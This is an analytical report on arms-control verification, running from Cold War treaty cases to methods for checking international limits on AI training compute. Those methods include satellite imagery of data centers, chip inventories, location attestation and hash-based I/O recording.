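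Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have allowed full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is plausible, since captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. The second holds only if the United States would have left Saddam in power once it knew he had no banned weapons. If it wanted to remove him anyway, inspections that found nothing would only have taken away its main justification for war.

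### Two Cold War comparisons

Coe and Vaynman pair two failed Cold War negotiations with two successful ones. The first pair is the missile freeze that President Johnson proposed in 1964, which failed, and SALT I, which succeeded in 1972. They argue that satellites made a closed deal possible by raising τ.

The Coe and Vaynman appendix dates SALT I to 1979 and says that the launch of American spy satellites was what changed in the 15 years after the freeze proposal. But SALT I was signed in 1972, only eight years after the proposal, and the United States had been photographing Soviet missile bases from orbit since before 1964. Better cameras and wider coverage did make American officials more confident. However, the negotiators also changed the limit from missiles to launchers, which satellites could monitor more easily, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better monitoring.

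According to a footnote in the appendix, the Soviet Union also opposed the freeze because it was behind in numbers. In the model's terms, by 1972 its temptation to keep arming had fallen and detection had improved, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The second pair is the failed talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s and the later talks that produced the INF Treaty. The claim here is that in both periods τ was too low without inspectors, and that negotiators made an open deal possible by designing inspections that revealed less. The agreed inspections, such as the limited scans at Votkinsk, fit this claim well.

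The evidence from the first round is weaker. Coe and Vaynman write that the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere" in 1980–83, but they cite a newspaper article from March 1987, when American negotiators were making that demand in the second round. The first talks broke down when American missiles arrived in Europe, before the two sides had seriously tested whether they could agree on inspections. The better comparison is within 1987, when Washington cut back its own inspection plan to protect American secrets. This is good evidence that the trade-off influenced the treaty's terms, but it does not show that the trade-off prevented a treaty in 1983.

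States also sometimes sign agreements they cannot monitor, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, so the existence of a treaty is poor evidence that its members could check compliance. Under the model, a treaty that cannot be monitored will not restrain a state that wants the banned weapons, and the 1972 ban did not restrain the Soviet Union.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

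Most weapons share some technology with civilian products, and this affects both conditions in the model. Political scientists use the term distinguishability for how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. When the two look alike, τ is low and the monitoring state needs closer access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors checking one use will see many others, so X rises quickly.

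| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | ICBMs in silos: satellites can count them, and inspectors would learn little about other forces | Large warships: spies can count them, but inspectors in a shipyard would see other ships |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Plants that make nuclear fuel: states need inspectors and can usually tolerate them | Anti-satellite weapons: states need inspectors but fear what they would learn |

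Nuclear technology can be controlled even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 depends on international inspectors. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about an army's tanks or aircraft, and West Germany could also benefit from showing Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

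The superpowers had more trouble with weapons for attacking satellites, which they discussed in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that trying to do so would require inspections that exposed too much about American satellites. The two sides never agreed on a ban, although they worked out inspections for missiles in the same decade.

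Another possible explanation for the success of SALT I is that Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. By 1971 its ICBMs sat in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known sites. American analysts could now easily tell the two apart, more because of what the Soviets had built than because satellites had improved.

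### Political change as an opening

The trade-off explains the form of the INF Treaty better than its timing. In her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman looks to domestic politics to explain the timing. She argues that a new leader, a change of ministers or public unrest makes rivals less sure what a government will do, and that this uncertainty can make an agreement more likely.

Political change can prompt an arms control agreement in two ways. States that expect each other to cooperate may see no need for a formal agreement until political change makes them doubtful. They then hedge by signing one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. If states expect each other to cheat, they see no point in an agreement until change suggests that the other side might comply. They may then risk one, but only with intensive monitoring.

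Suppose a state gains 4 from an agreement if its rival complies, loses 10 if the rival cheats undetected, and gets 0 if it stays out. Inspections cost 1 and would catch nine in ten cheaters before they did any harm. The table shows the state's expected payoff from signing.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Agreement without inspections | Agreement with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 2.5 |
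| 50 percent | −3 | 0.5 |
| 90 percent | −8.6 | −1.5 |

A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat should refuse both agreements. If political change lowers its estimate to 50 percent, it should accept the agreement with inspections, although it still has no reason to trust its rival.

This resembles what happened in 1987. Vaynman writes that Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel on September 10 to decide how much verification the INF Treaty needed. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts "likely enabled" the treaty, but says there are few precise accounts of Soviet thinking at the time.

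Political change often produces no agreement. The Soviet Union changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and its delegation walked out of the missile talks in between. These cases do not refute Vaynman, who claims only that such changes make agreements more likely on average, but they do suggest that it mattered who the new leader was. Gorbachev wanted an agreement and was willing to overrule his generals to get it, and rivals had begun to see signs of this before the treaty. Vaynman's explanation is also compatible with the trade-off, because uncertainty can make inspections worth trying, but the two sides still have to find ones they can both accept.

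### Who decides how much detection is enough

Officials have to estimate τ and W, and Nancy Gallagher, an American scholar of arms control, argues that political beliefs determine the estimates. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), she traces how the American standard for verification changed. In the first nuclear decade, the United States wanted proof that inspections worked before it accepted any limits. In the 1960s, Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues argued for the looser standard of "adequate" verification, which a state's own satellites and other sensors could meet for modest limits. They expected the two sides to settle doubts about compliance through further negotiation.

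Many officials who took office with Reagan in 1981 rejected this reasoning, although American satellites had not become worse since 1972. They believed Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, so they saw more danger in each possible violation.

The model can represent this disagreement. Suppose two senators agree that the United States has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, but disagree about how much successful cheating would be worth to the Soviet Union. For the senator who puts the value at 16, the treaty passes the test because it requires only a 37 percent chance of detection, while for the one who puts it at 19, it fails because it requires 62 percent. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly traces disputes about whether a treaty is verifiable to assumptions about motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses, which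 satellite photographs cannot settle directly.

Coe and Vaynman accept that hawks and doves disagree, but they think the disagreement matters because of the trade-off. If inspections carried no risk, a government could demand as much inspection as its most suspicious members wanted. This works only if those members would accept a treaty once they had enough inspections. The dissertation *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) found that opponents of test bans made verification harder to agree on in order to block the bans. The Reagan administration eventually announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it.

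The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group that supported New START, accused Republican senators of a similar inconsistency. Its staff wrote that many of the senators were judging the treaty's verification by a different standard from the one they had used for President George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia. The charge is partly convincing, since the earlier treaty had almost no verification measures of its own. But relations with Russia had worsened by 2010, so a senator could also have had honest reasons to want stronger verification.

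Sometimes a government gives up easy verification because it wants to keep a weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a dispute inside the Nixon administration over the ABM Treaty. Some officials favored a complete ban on missile defenses, partly because a ban on all testing would have made cheating much harder to hide. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted the United States to keep testing because they believed American technology would eventually win. The final treaty allowed limited sites and tests, and negotiators had to write complicated definitions so that each side could check the other's compliance.

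Maurer uses the case to show that people support the same treaty for different reasons. Officials at the State Department wanted to stop a dangerous technology. Laird and Packard wanted to hold back Soviet defenses while Congress was refusing to pay for more American ones. Monitoring made this compromise possible by letting both groups check the limit, but it did not determine their goals.

### The case against arms control

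Skeptics think that better monitoring does not solve the main problem. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states, because the hostility that makes it desirable also keeps them from giving up weapons they may need. States without serious quarrels, he argued, hardly need an agreement. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, similarly says in *Wellen and Ford*, a published exchange on verification, that conservatives would not worry much about a rival's weapons if they believed it had good intentions.

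*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) updates Gray's argument. Dodge wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favors stronger nuclear forces. Her main complaint is that authoritarian governments break their promises and rarely face consequences, while democracies keep theirs. Germany violated the Versailles treaty from the start, and Japan and Germany later built more warships than their agreements allowed. Democratic leaders who have praised a treaty in public are reluctant to admit it is failing. She recommends that an independent team challenge the assumptions behind every American negotiation, and that the government say in advance how it would respond to violations.

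People who support arms control also worry about enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), summarizing a debate about abolishing nuclear weapons, noted that even with perfect verification, other states would still need a way to stop a violator. In the earlier example, if A punishes only half the violations it detects, the required τ doubles, from 37 percent to about 75 percent when W is 16. When W is 19, τ would have to exceed 100 percent, so no closed deal can hold.

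Gray's argument is too strong as a general rule. Rivals can have a serious quarrel and still prefer to pursue it at lower cost, which is all the Coe and Vaynman model requires. The ABM Treaty limited weapons that both sides considered important while they were still enemies, and it lasted 30 years. The United States also penalized the Soviet Union for its largest known violation of that treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, by refusing to conclude another treaty until the radar came down.

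Some of Dodge's evidence is also weaker than she suggests. She writes that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defense, but according to Maurer it allowed research and some testing. She treats the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972 as proof that American restraint had failed, but SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States was adding them too.

The INF Treaty is weaker evidence against the skeptics. It eliminated a class of missiles, but only after Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy, so it partly fits Gray's claim that arms control succeeds when hostility is already fading. But in 1987 it was still far from certain that the rivalry would end, and the inspections let the Reagan administration sign despite that uncertainty.

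### Correcting a belief and checking a promise

Monitoring can correct one side's false belief about what the other already has, and it can make a promise about the future checkable. The example of North and South in Section 1 was mainly about belief, since North used its camera to learn whether South had armed. In the Coe and Vaynman model, A's monitoring changes B's decision, because B knows that A would probably catch it cheating.

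The bomber and missile gaps are the clearest cases of reconnaissance correcting a mistaken belief, but neither correction led to an arms agreement. The photographs helped Eisenhower refuse to buy more bombers, but the American missile buildup continued after 1961, partly because photographs could not show what the Soviets would build next.

New evidence does not always change a belief, either. SIPRI concluded that states tend to use evidence to support attitudes they already hold. The Air Force's dissent from the September 1961 missile estimate is an example. Accurate information can also be alarming. Western governments had more reason to fear the Soviet biological weapons program after they learned how large it was.

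The agreements of 1972 and 1987 depended much more on promises that each side could check. By 1972 American analysts already had a good count of Soviet silos. SALT I gave the United States a Soviet promise not to build more, which satellites could check for as long as the agreement lasted. The INF inspectors improved American knowledge of existing missiles, but the treaty's main value was that each side could watch the other destroy its missiles and then look for new ones.

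The two effects combined in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. The joint measurements of 1988 helped correct the American error about Kazakh rock and gave negotiators a tested way to check future explosions.

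## What can be seen of AI development from outside

Most proposals for checking agreements on AI focus on compute, the processing done by AI chips, because it is the part of AI development most like the missile silos that satellites could count in 1972. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, argues that developers need large amounts of compute to build the most advanced AI. A government would have trouble hiding 100,000 chips that run day and night, though it could keep a new algorithm on a laptop.

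### Why a large training run leaves traces

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Researchers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, and they usually compare chips with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how that research group tracks data centers, gives the H100's top speed as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 H100s average 40 percent of that speed, they will perform about 10²⁷ operations in five months.

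Each H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the total for 100,000 H100s, including servers and networks, at about 130 megawatts (MW). Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so the operator needs a great deal of cooling equipment, most of it outdoors.

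Smaller facilities are much harder to recognize. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs fade as a facility shrinks. The table combines its descriptions with the number of operations a facility of each size could perform in five months, under the same 40 percent assumption.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Operations in five months | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|---|
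| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 10²⁷ | Large buildings, many cooling units, a substation |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and the draft treaty at 10²⁴. An analyst with satellite images would have a good chance of noticing a site large enough to exceed the highest limit in five months. The analyst would have to find a single container to enforce the lowest limit from outside.

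### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI's researchers tell a data center from a warehouse or factory by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation. The best commercial images they buy show details of 30 centimeters or less, enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. In December 2026 they estimated that their database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database belong to companies that had announced them or applied for permits.

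The images also help check public claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that the two did not always match.

Satellites become less reliable for identifying data centers smaller than around 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Some large sites are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, but according to Epoch AI, one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

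Infrared cameras can detect waste heat, but an operator may be able to disperse it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed that gives off up to 200 MW of heat. If the heat mixes into water 100 meters across and 10 meters deep, a current of 0.17 meters per second carries 170 cubic meters past the site every second, and 200 MW warms it by only about 0.3 °C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by that much.

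Building such a site would be easier to notice than running it. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the site's power cable. Technicians would also have to reach the chips for repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues think a government would find it easier to put the chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

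### From cooling towers to compute at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips, built the campus in Inner Mongolia. It has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, which left four buildings. They estimated the compute in four steps.

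1. **Cooling to power capacity.** They identified the type, size and number of cooling units and estimated how much heat these could remove. The answer was enough for 286 MW of computing equipment.
2. **Capacity to power in use.** Three of the buildings appeared to be running. The images showed colored traces left by moving fans, and at single buildings also water vapor or parked cars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also takes into account a report that only about 76 percent of the server racks in the area were occupied. That gives 170 MW for the three buildings.
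3. **Power to chips.** No image showed the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. This works out at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network.
4. **Chips to compute.** A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an H100. With a small contribution from the older chips, the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

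The world's largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7 percent of its computing capacity. Horinger uses 18 percent as much power, and the rest of the gap arises because its Huawei chips do less computing per watt.

Cottier and Bye give the estimate a wide 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 13 percent of Colossus 2. Their main conclusion holds anywhere in that range, since Horinger would be far smaller than Colossus 2 even at the top. But a treaty that capped each site at 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to enforce with this method, because Horinger could be well under or well over the limit.

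Part of the uncertainty comes from the cooling equipment, since manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's formula predicts. Where the group had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But it had adjusted the formula using those same cases, so the formula could be less accurate at a new site. The group's further analysis suggests that 80 percent of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

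The type of chip matters as much as the power in estimating a site's compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site that uses 169 MW, almost the same as Horinger, but estimates its compute at only 32,000 H100-equivalents because the site probably uses a weaker Nvidia chip. An analyst who knew the power perfectly could still be wrong about the compute by a factor of 2.5. At Horinger, Huawei's documents indicated what kind of servers it had installed, but a government running a secret site would not publish such documents.

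### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data center's consumption barely changes. Utility records could therefore draw attention to a hidden site, satellites can photograph the transmission lines that supply it, and inspectors could then visit.

A steady load of 10 MW does not prove that a facility is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw much more than 10 MW. Aluminum smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. A facility with 100 H100s uses about as much power as any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

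The records already exist, but they belong to utilities in the country being monitored. According to the draft treaty, governments are likely to share these records fairly readily because the records are less sensitive than most intelligence. A government could also avoid the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might secretly power even 100,000 H100s with such reactors.

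### Chip sales and money

Chips are easier to follow from the factory than to find afterward, because few companies can make the best ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center, and could halt production as a last resort. This would require the cooperation of the few countries where the factories are.

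Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. On that estimate, a hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips, which is still close to the size of xAI's Colossus 2 data center.

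Officials enforcing export controls have also missed large numbers of chips or learned of them late. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei kept up its output in 2024 and 2025 with a stockpile of chips made by TSMC. Chinese local governments approved 39 data centers that were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips covered by American export restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The approvals revealed the plans but not where the chips would come from. Customs records don't reliably show the source either, because smugglers don't declare their cargo honestly.

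Financial records can fill some gaps. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips partly from company accounts. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system, modeled on anti-money-laundering checks, to flag purchases that suggest someone is preparing a large training run. Banks already do similar monitoring, but nobody has set up such a system for an AI treaty.

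Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost around $380 million, which is hard to hide in a company's accounts, and a 0.1 MW site would cost about $4 million. A state that makes its own chips and pays domestic suppliers might leave few foreign records of either site.

### Informants

Someone who works at a site can reveal its purpose, which a photograph usually cannot. A large project needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think that within a year governments could use spies, leaks and whistleblowers to check an AI agreement.

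But governments cannot rely on informants alone. American agencies doubted Penkovsky until photographs supported his reports, and the defector from the Soviet biological weapons program came forward years after the program began. A small site also employs fewer people who might become informants.

### What a count of data centers leaves out

A limit on compute would be a counting rule, like the limit on silos. But a silo has one purpose, while a data center can train a new model one month and run models for customers the next, with no change visible from above. To tell the two uses apart, a government would need inspectors or checks on the chips.

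Companies may also use chips they don't own. SpaceX's AI business owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor use some of them. Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. A count of data centers in China would not include this rented computing power.

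Satellites also cannot show how good a developer's algorithms are or what its unreleased models can do. A developer can get better models from the same building by improving its algorithms, just as the superpowers fitted more warheads into the same number of silos. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* attributes half of progress in AI capabilities to algorithms and data and half to training compute. If that is roughly right, outside monitoring can measure only about half of what drives progress.

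### Smaller sites and cheaper training

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, and the requirement halves every year. A developer would now need 10,000 H100s for five months, and analysts would probably notice the cooling equipment in satellite images. Three years later, 1,250 would be enough for a run of the same length, and the site would look much like a hospital from above. A treaty could lower its limit each year to keep up, but analysts would then have to find ever smaller facilities, whereas missile silos did not become harder to see as missiles improved.

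A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. This used to be impractical for large models because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods let them exchange less. Ten buildings with 1,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 10,000, and none would have the larger site's distinctive cooling equipment.

Dispersal, however, gives analysts more chances to catch the cheater. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding each building, and finding one does not help them find the others, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. In practice, the first discovery would probably help them find others, because investigators could question the staff and trace the suppliers.

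Developers can also add abilities to a model after its main training run, for instance by having it practice on difficult problems. This post-training can take much less compute, and the developer can start with a model that someone else trained. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training. On the earlier assumption, 100 H100s could reach that limit in about two weeks. A satellite would have almost no chance of detecting this, even if it photographed the building every day.

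### How large a hidden facility could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, monitors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain.

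A separate estimate comes from a researcher at the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* scenario has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The researcher's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Out of 20.2 million chips, that is about 100,000, which matches the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. The match is only mild support, because both estimates rely heavily on judgment about how well a government could hide a site.

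Monitors would have more warning of a new site than of a converted one. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first signs of operation, about as long as the Soviet Union took to build a missile base in 1961. A government that moved chips into an existing factory could skip most of the visible construction.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been the largest in the world in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A cluster that size is now about 9 percent as large as Colossus 2. The size of the largest single site has doubled roughly every seven months, so a hidden facility would soon fall far behind if open development continued at that rate. If an agreement froze the declared sites, the hidden facility would not fall behind, and better algorithms would make it more capable every year.

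## What inspectors would have to establish inside a data center

Satellites can find large data centers but cannot show what the chips inside are doing, so someone also has to check the chips' work from inside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that outside monitoring could only play a supporting role in checking rules on AI development.

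Inspectors might have to establish four things. From easiest to hardest, these are that the declared chips are present, that they stay in place, that nobody has used them for a training run above an agreed limit, and that a finished model lacks some dangerous ability.

### Counting the chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adapted nuclear inspection methods into a procedure for counting chips.

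1. The host state declares the type, location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip on its territory.
2. Inspectors arrive at short notice and name a random sample of the identifiers listed for that site.
3. Staff lead them to those chips, and the inspectors check that each one is there and shows no sign of tampering.
4. The inspectors also count the chips in the server rooms and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. They watch the exits so that nobody can move chips ahead of them.

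Staff might say that they had just sent a missing chip to another site, so Baker suggests requiring each site to keep its chips for a minimum period. The identifiers can be simple. Harack and colleagues mention gluing glitter to a chip and photographing the pattern, which would be very hard to copy.

If a site declared 100,000 chips but had secretly removed 5,000, inspectors who checked 60 at random from the list would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it had removed only 500, they would need about 600 checks for the same chance. Worldwide, if all 20.2 million advanced AI chips were on a list and 10,000 had disappeared, about 4,700 random checks would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, checks about 25,000 seals a year.

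Checking a random sample of declared chips can show that some have disappeared, but not whether the host has others it never declared. INF inspectors had the same problem, since they could search a listed missile base but not an unlisted building nearby. Baker's procedure therefore also covers chip factories. Instruments on the machines would record output, investigators would track purchases of materials, and portal monitoring would catch undeclared shipments. Baker offers this as evidence that reliable counting is possible and does not recommend the whole system as policy.

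The agreement also has to define which chips it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis and say more research is needed on whether these could be used for a violation. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized ones.

Counting would reveal fairly little else. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector walking through a data center sees the layout, equipment and cables, which are mostly what the inspection is meant to check. The inspector cannot read a model's contents by looking at a server. The risk of exposing secrets rises if the building also holds military equipment, so they advise states to keep it separate.

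The larger obstacle may be getting a list of the hardware. Krawec (2026), who examined 24 IAEA tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rated compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand them. A public database of news, patents and shipping records would be much easier, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

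### Keeping the chips in place

After counting the chips, inspectors could leave cameras and seals in place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes advanced AI will probably kill everyone if development continues as it is, has studied how to enforce a halt to that development. In its March 2026 *Summary* of that work, MIRI judges that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

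Maintenance would complicate inspection because AI chips often fail, and a technician replacing one could also tamper with nearby chips. Either an inspector would have to watch every repair, or the operator would have to leave failed chips in place for a while.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the number, the round trip was at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area without revealing the exact building.

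The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. According to MIRI, chipmakers did not design the security of current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

Armed forces would object to any system that showed where their computers were. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect a data center built into a shipping container and seal it before the owner moved it to a secret location. Sensors inside would report any tampering, but they might also reveal the location. The other side could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out how far away each container was from the time its sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative.

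### Accounting for the chips' time

A limit on training runs requires the host to explain how it used its chips. Inspectors know roughly how many operations the declared chips could have performed. They subtract the operations that the host has proved went to legal work and check whether the remainder would be enough for a banned run.

A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in five months. If the limit for a training run is 10²⁵ operations, the host must account for at least 90 percent of that computation. The required share rises over longer periods because a developer can pause a secret run and resume it later. Over a year, the host would have to account for about 96 percent. If ten such sites could pool their unexplained computing time, the share would rise to about 99.6 percent.

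To prove what a chip did, the operator keeps records and lets inspectors test a sample. In a training run, for example, the operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose two consecutive copies, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the training between them. If the result matches the second copy, the record is probably accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces this approach to a method called proof of learning.

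Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the result through rounding. Inspectors must therefore allow for small mismatches, and a cheater could hide information in them.

Other checks do not require anyone to see the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the study that MIRI summarized, favors slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and one slow link to the outside that carries 10 megabytes a second. Sending customers 10,000 fragments of text a second, at about 200 bytes each, would use a fifth of that link. But each step in training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces about 200 gigabytes of updates. Those would take more than five hours to send, and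 a training run takes many thousands of steps. Newer training methods that exchange updates less often weaken this check.

Inspectors could also measure a chip's power use. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data could not reliably show what a chip was doing. Researchers have since run experiments. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) used measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. The recordings covered training, answering questions and work unrelated to AI. They also included short bursts of training hidden in work the operator had declared as answering questions. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) builds on related work, including a 2023 system that used magnetic signals to detect chips secretly mining cryptocurrency.

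Harack and colleagues note that sampling a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can be enough to extract data from it, even in a protected mode. The H200 recordings appear to contain 10 million current samples a second. A host would probably insist that such detailed readings stay in a sealed device that reports only whether they match the declared work.

### Why neither side would trust the other's chips

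Most of these checks need a computer to record or compare data, and the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on whose computer to use. Officials in each country would suspect a device built around the other's chips of sending secrets home.

Inspecting some of the chips would not show that all of them can be trusted. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to map them all without destroying the chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. A government could take apart 50 chips, find nothing wrong and still not know whether the next one had been altered. Watching the chips being made might help, but it would expose some of the manufacturers' most valuable secrets.

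*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a hash-based recorder that avoids the problem. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file.

1. All data entering or leaving the data center passes through a few monitored cables. Inspectors make sure there are no others.
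2. The inspecting side's equipment calculates a hash of everything that passes and sends only the hashes home.
3. On the way out, the hashes go through an optical splitter, a piece of glass fiber that divides a beam of light in two. The host reads its copy to confirm that the inspectors are sending nothing but correct hashes. The splitter has no electronics, so there is no chip to distrust.
4. The host stores the original data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host delivers the matching data to a sealed facility.
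5. Computers there confirm that the data produce the same hashes, repeat the declared work and report whether it was legal.

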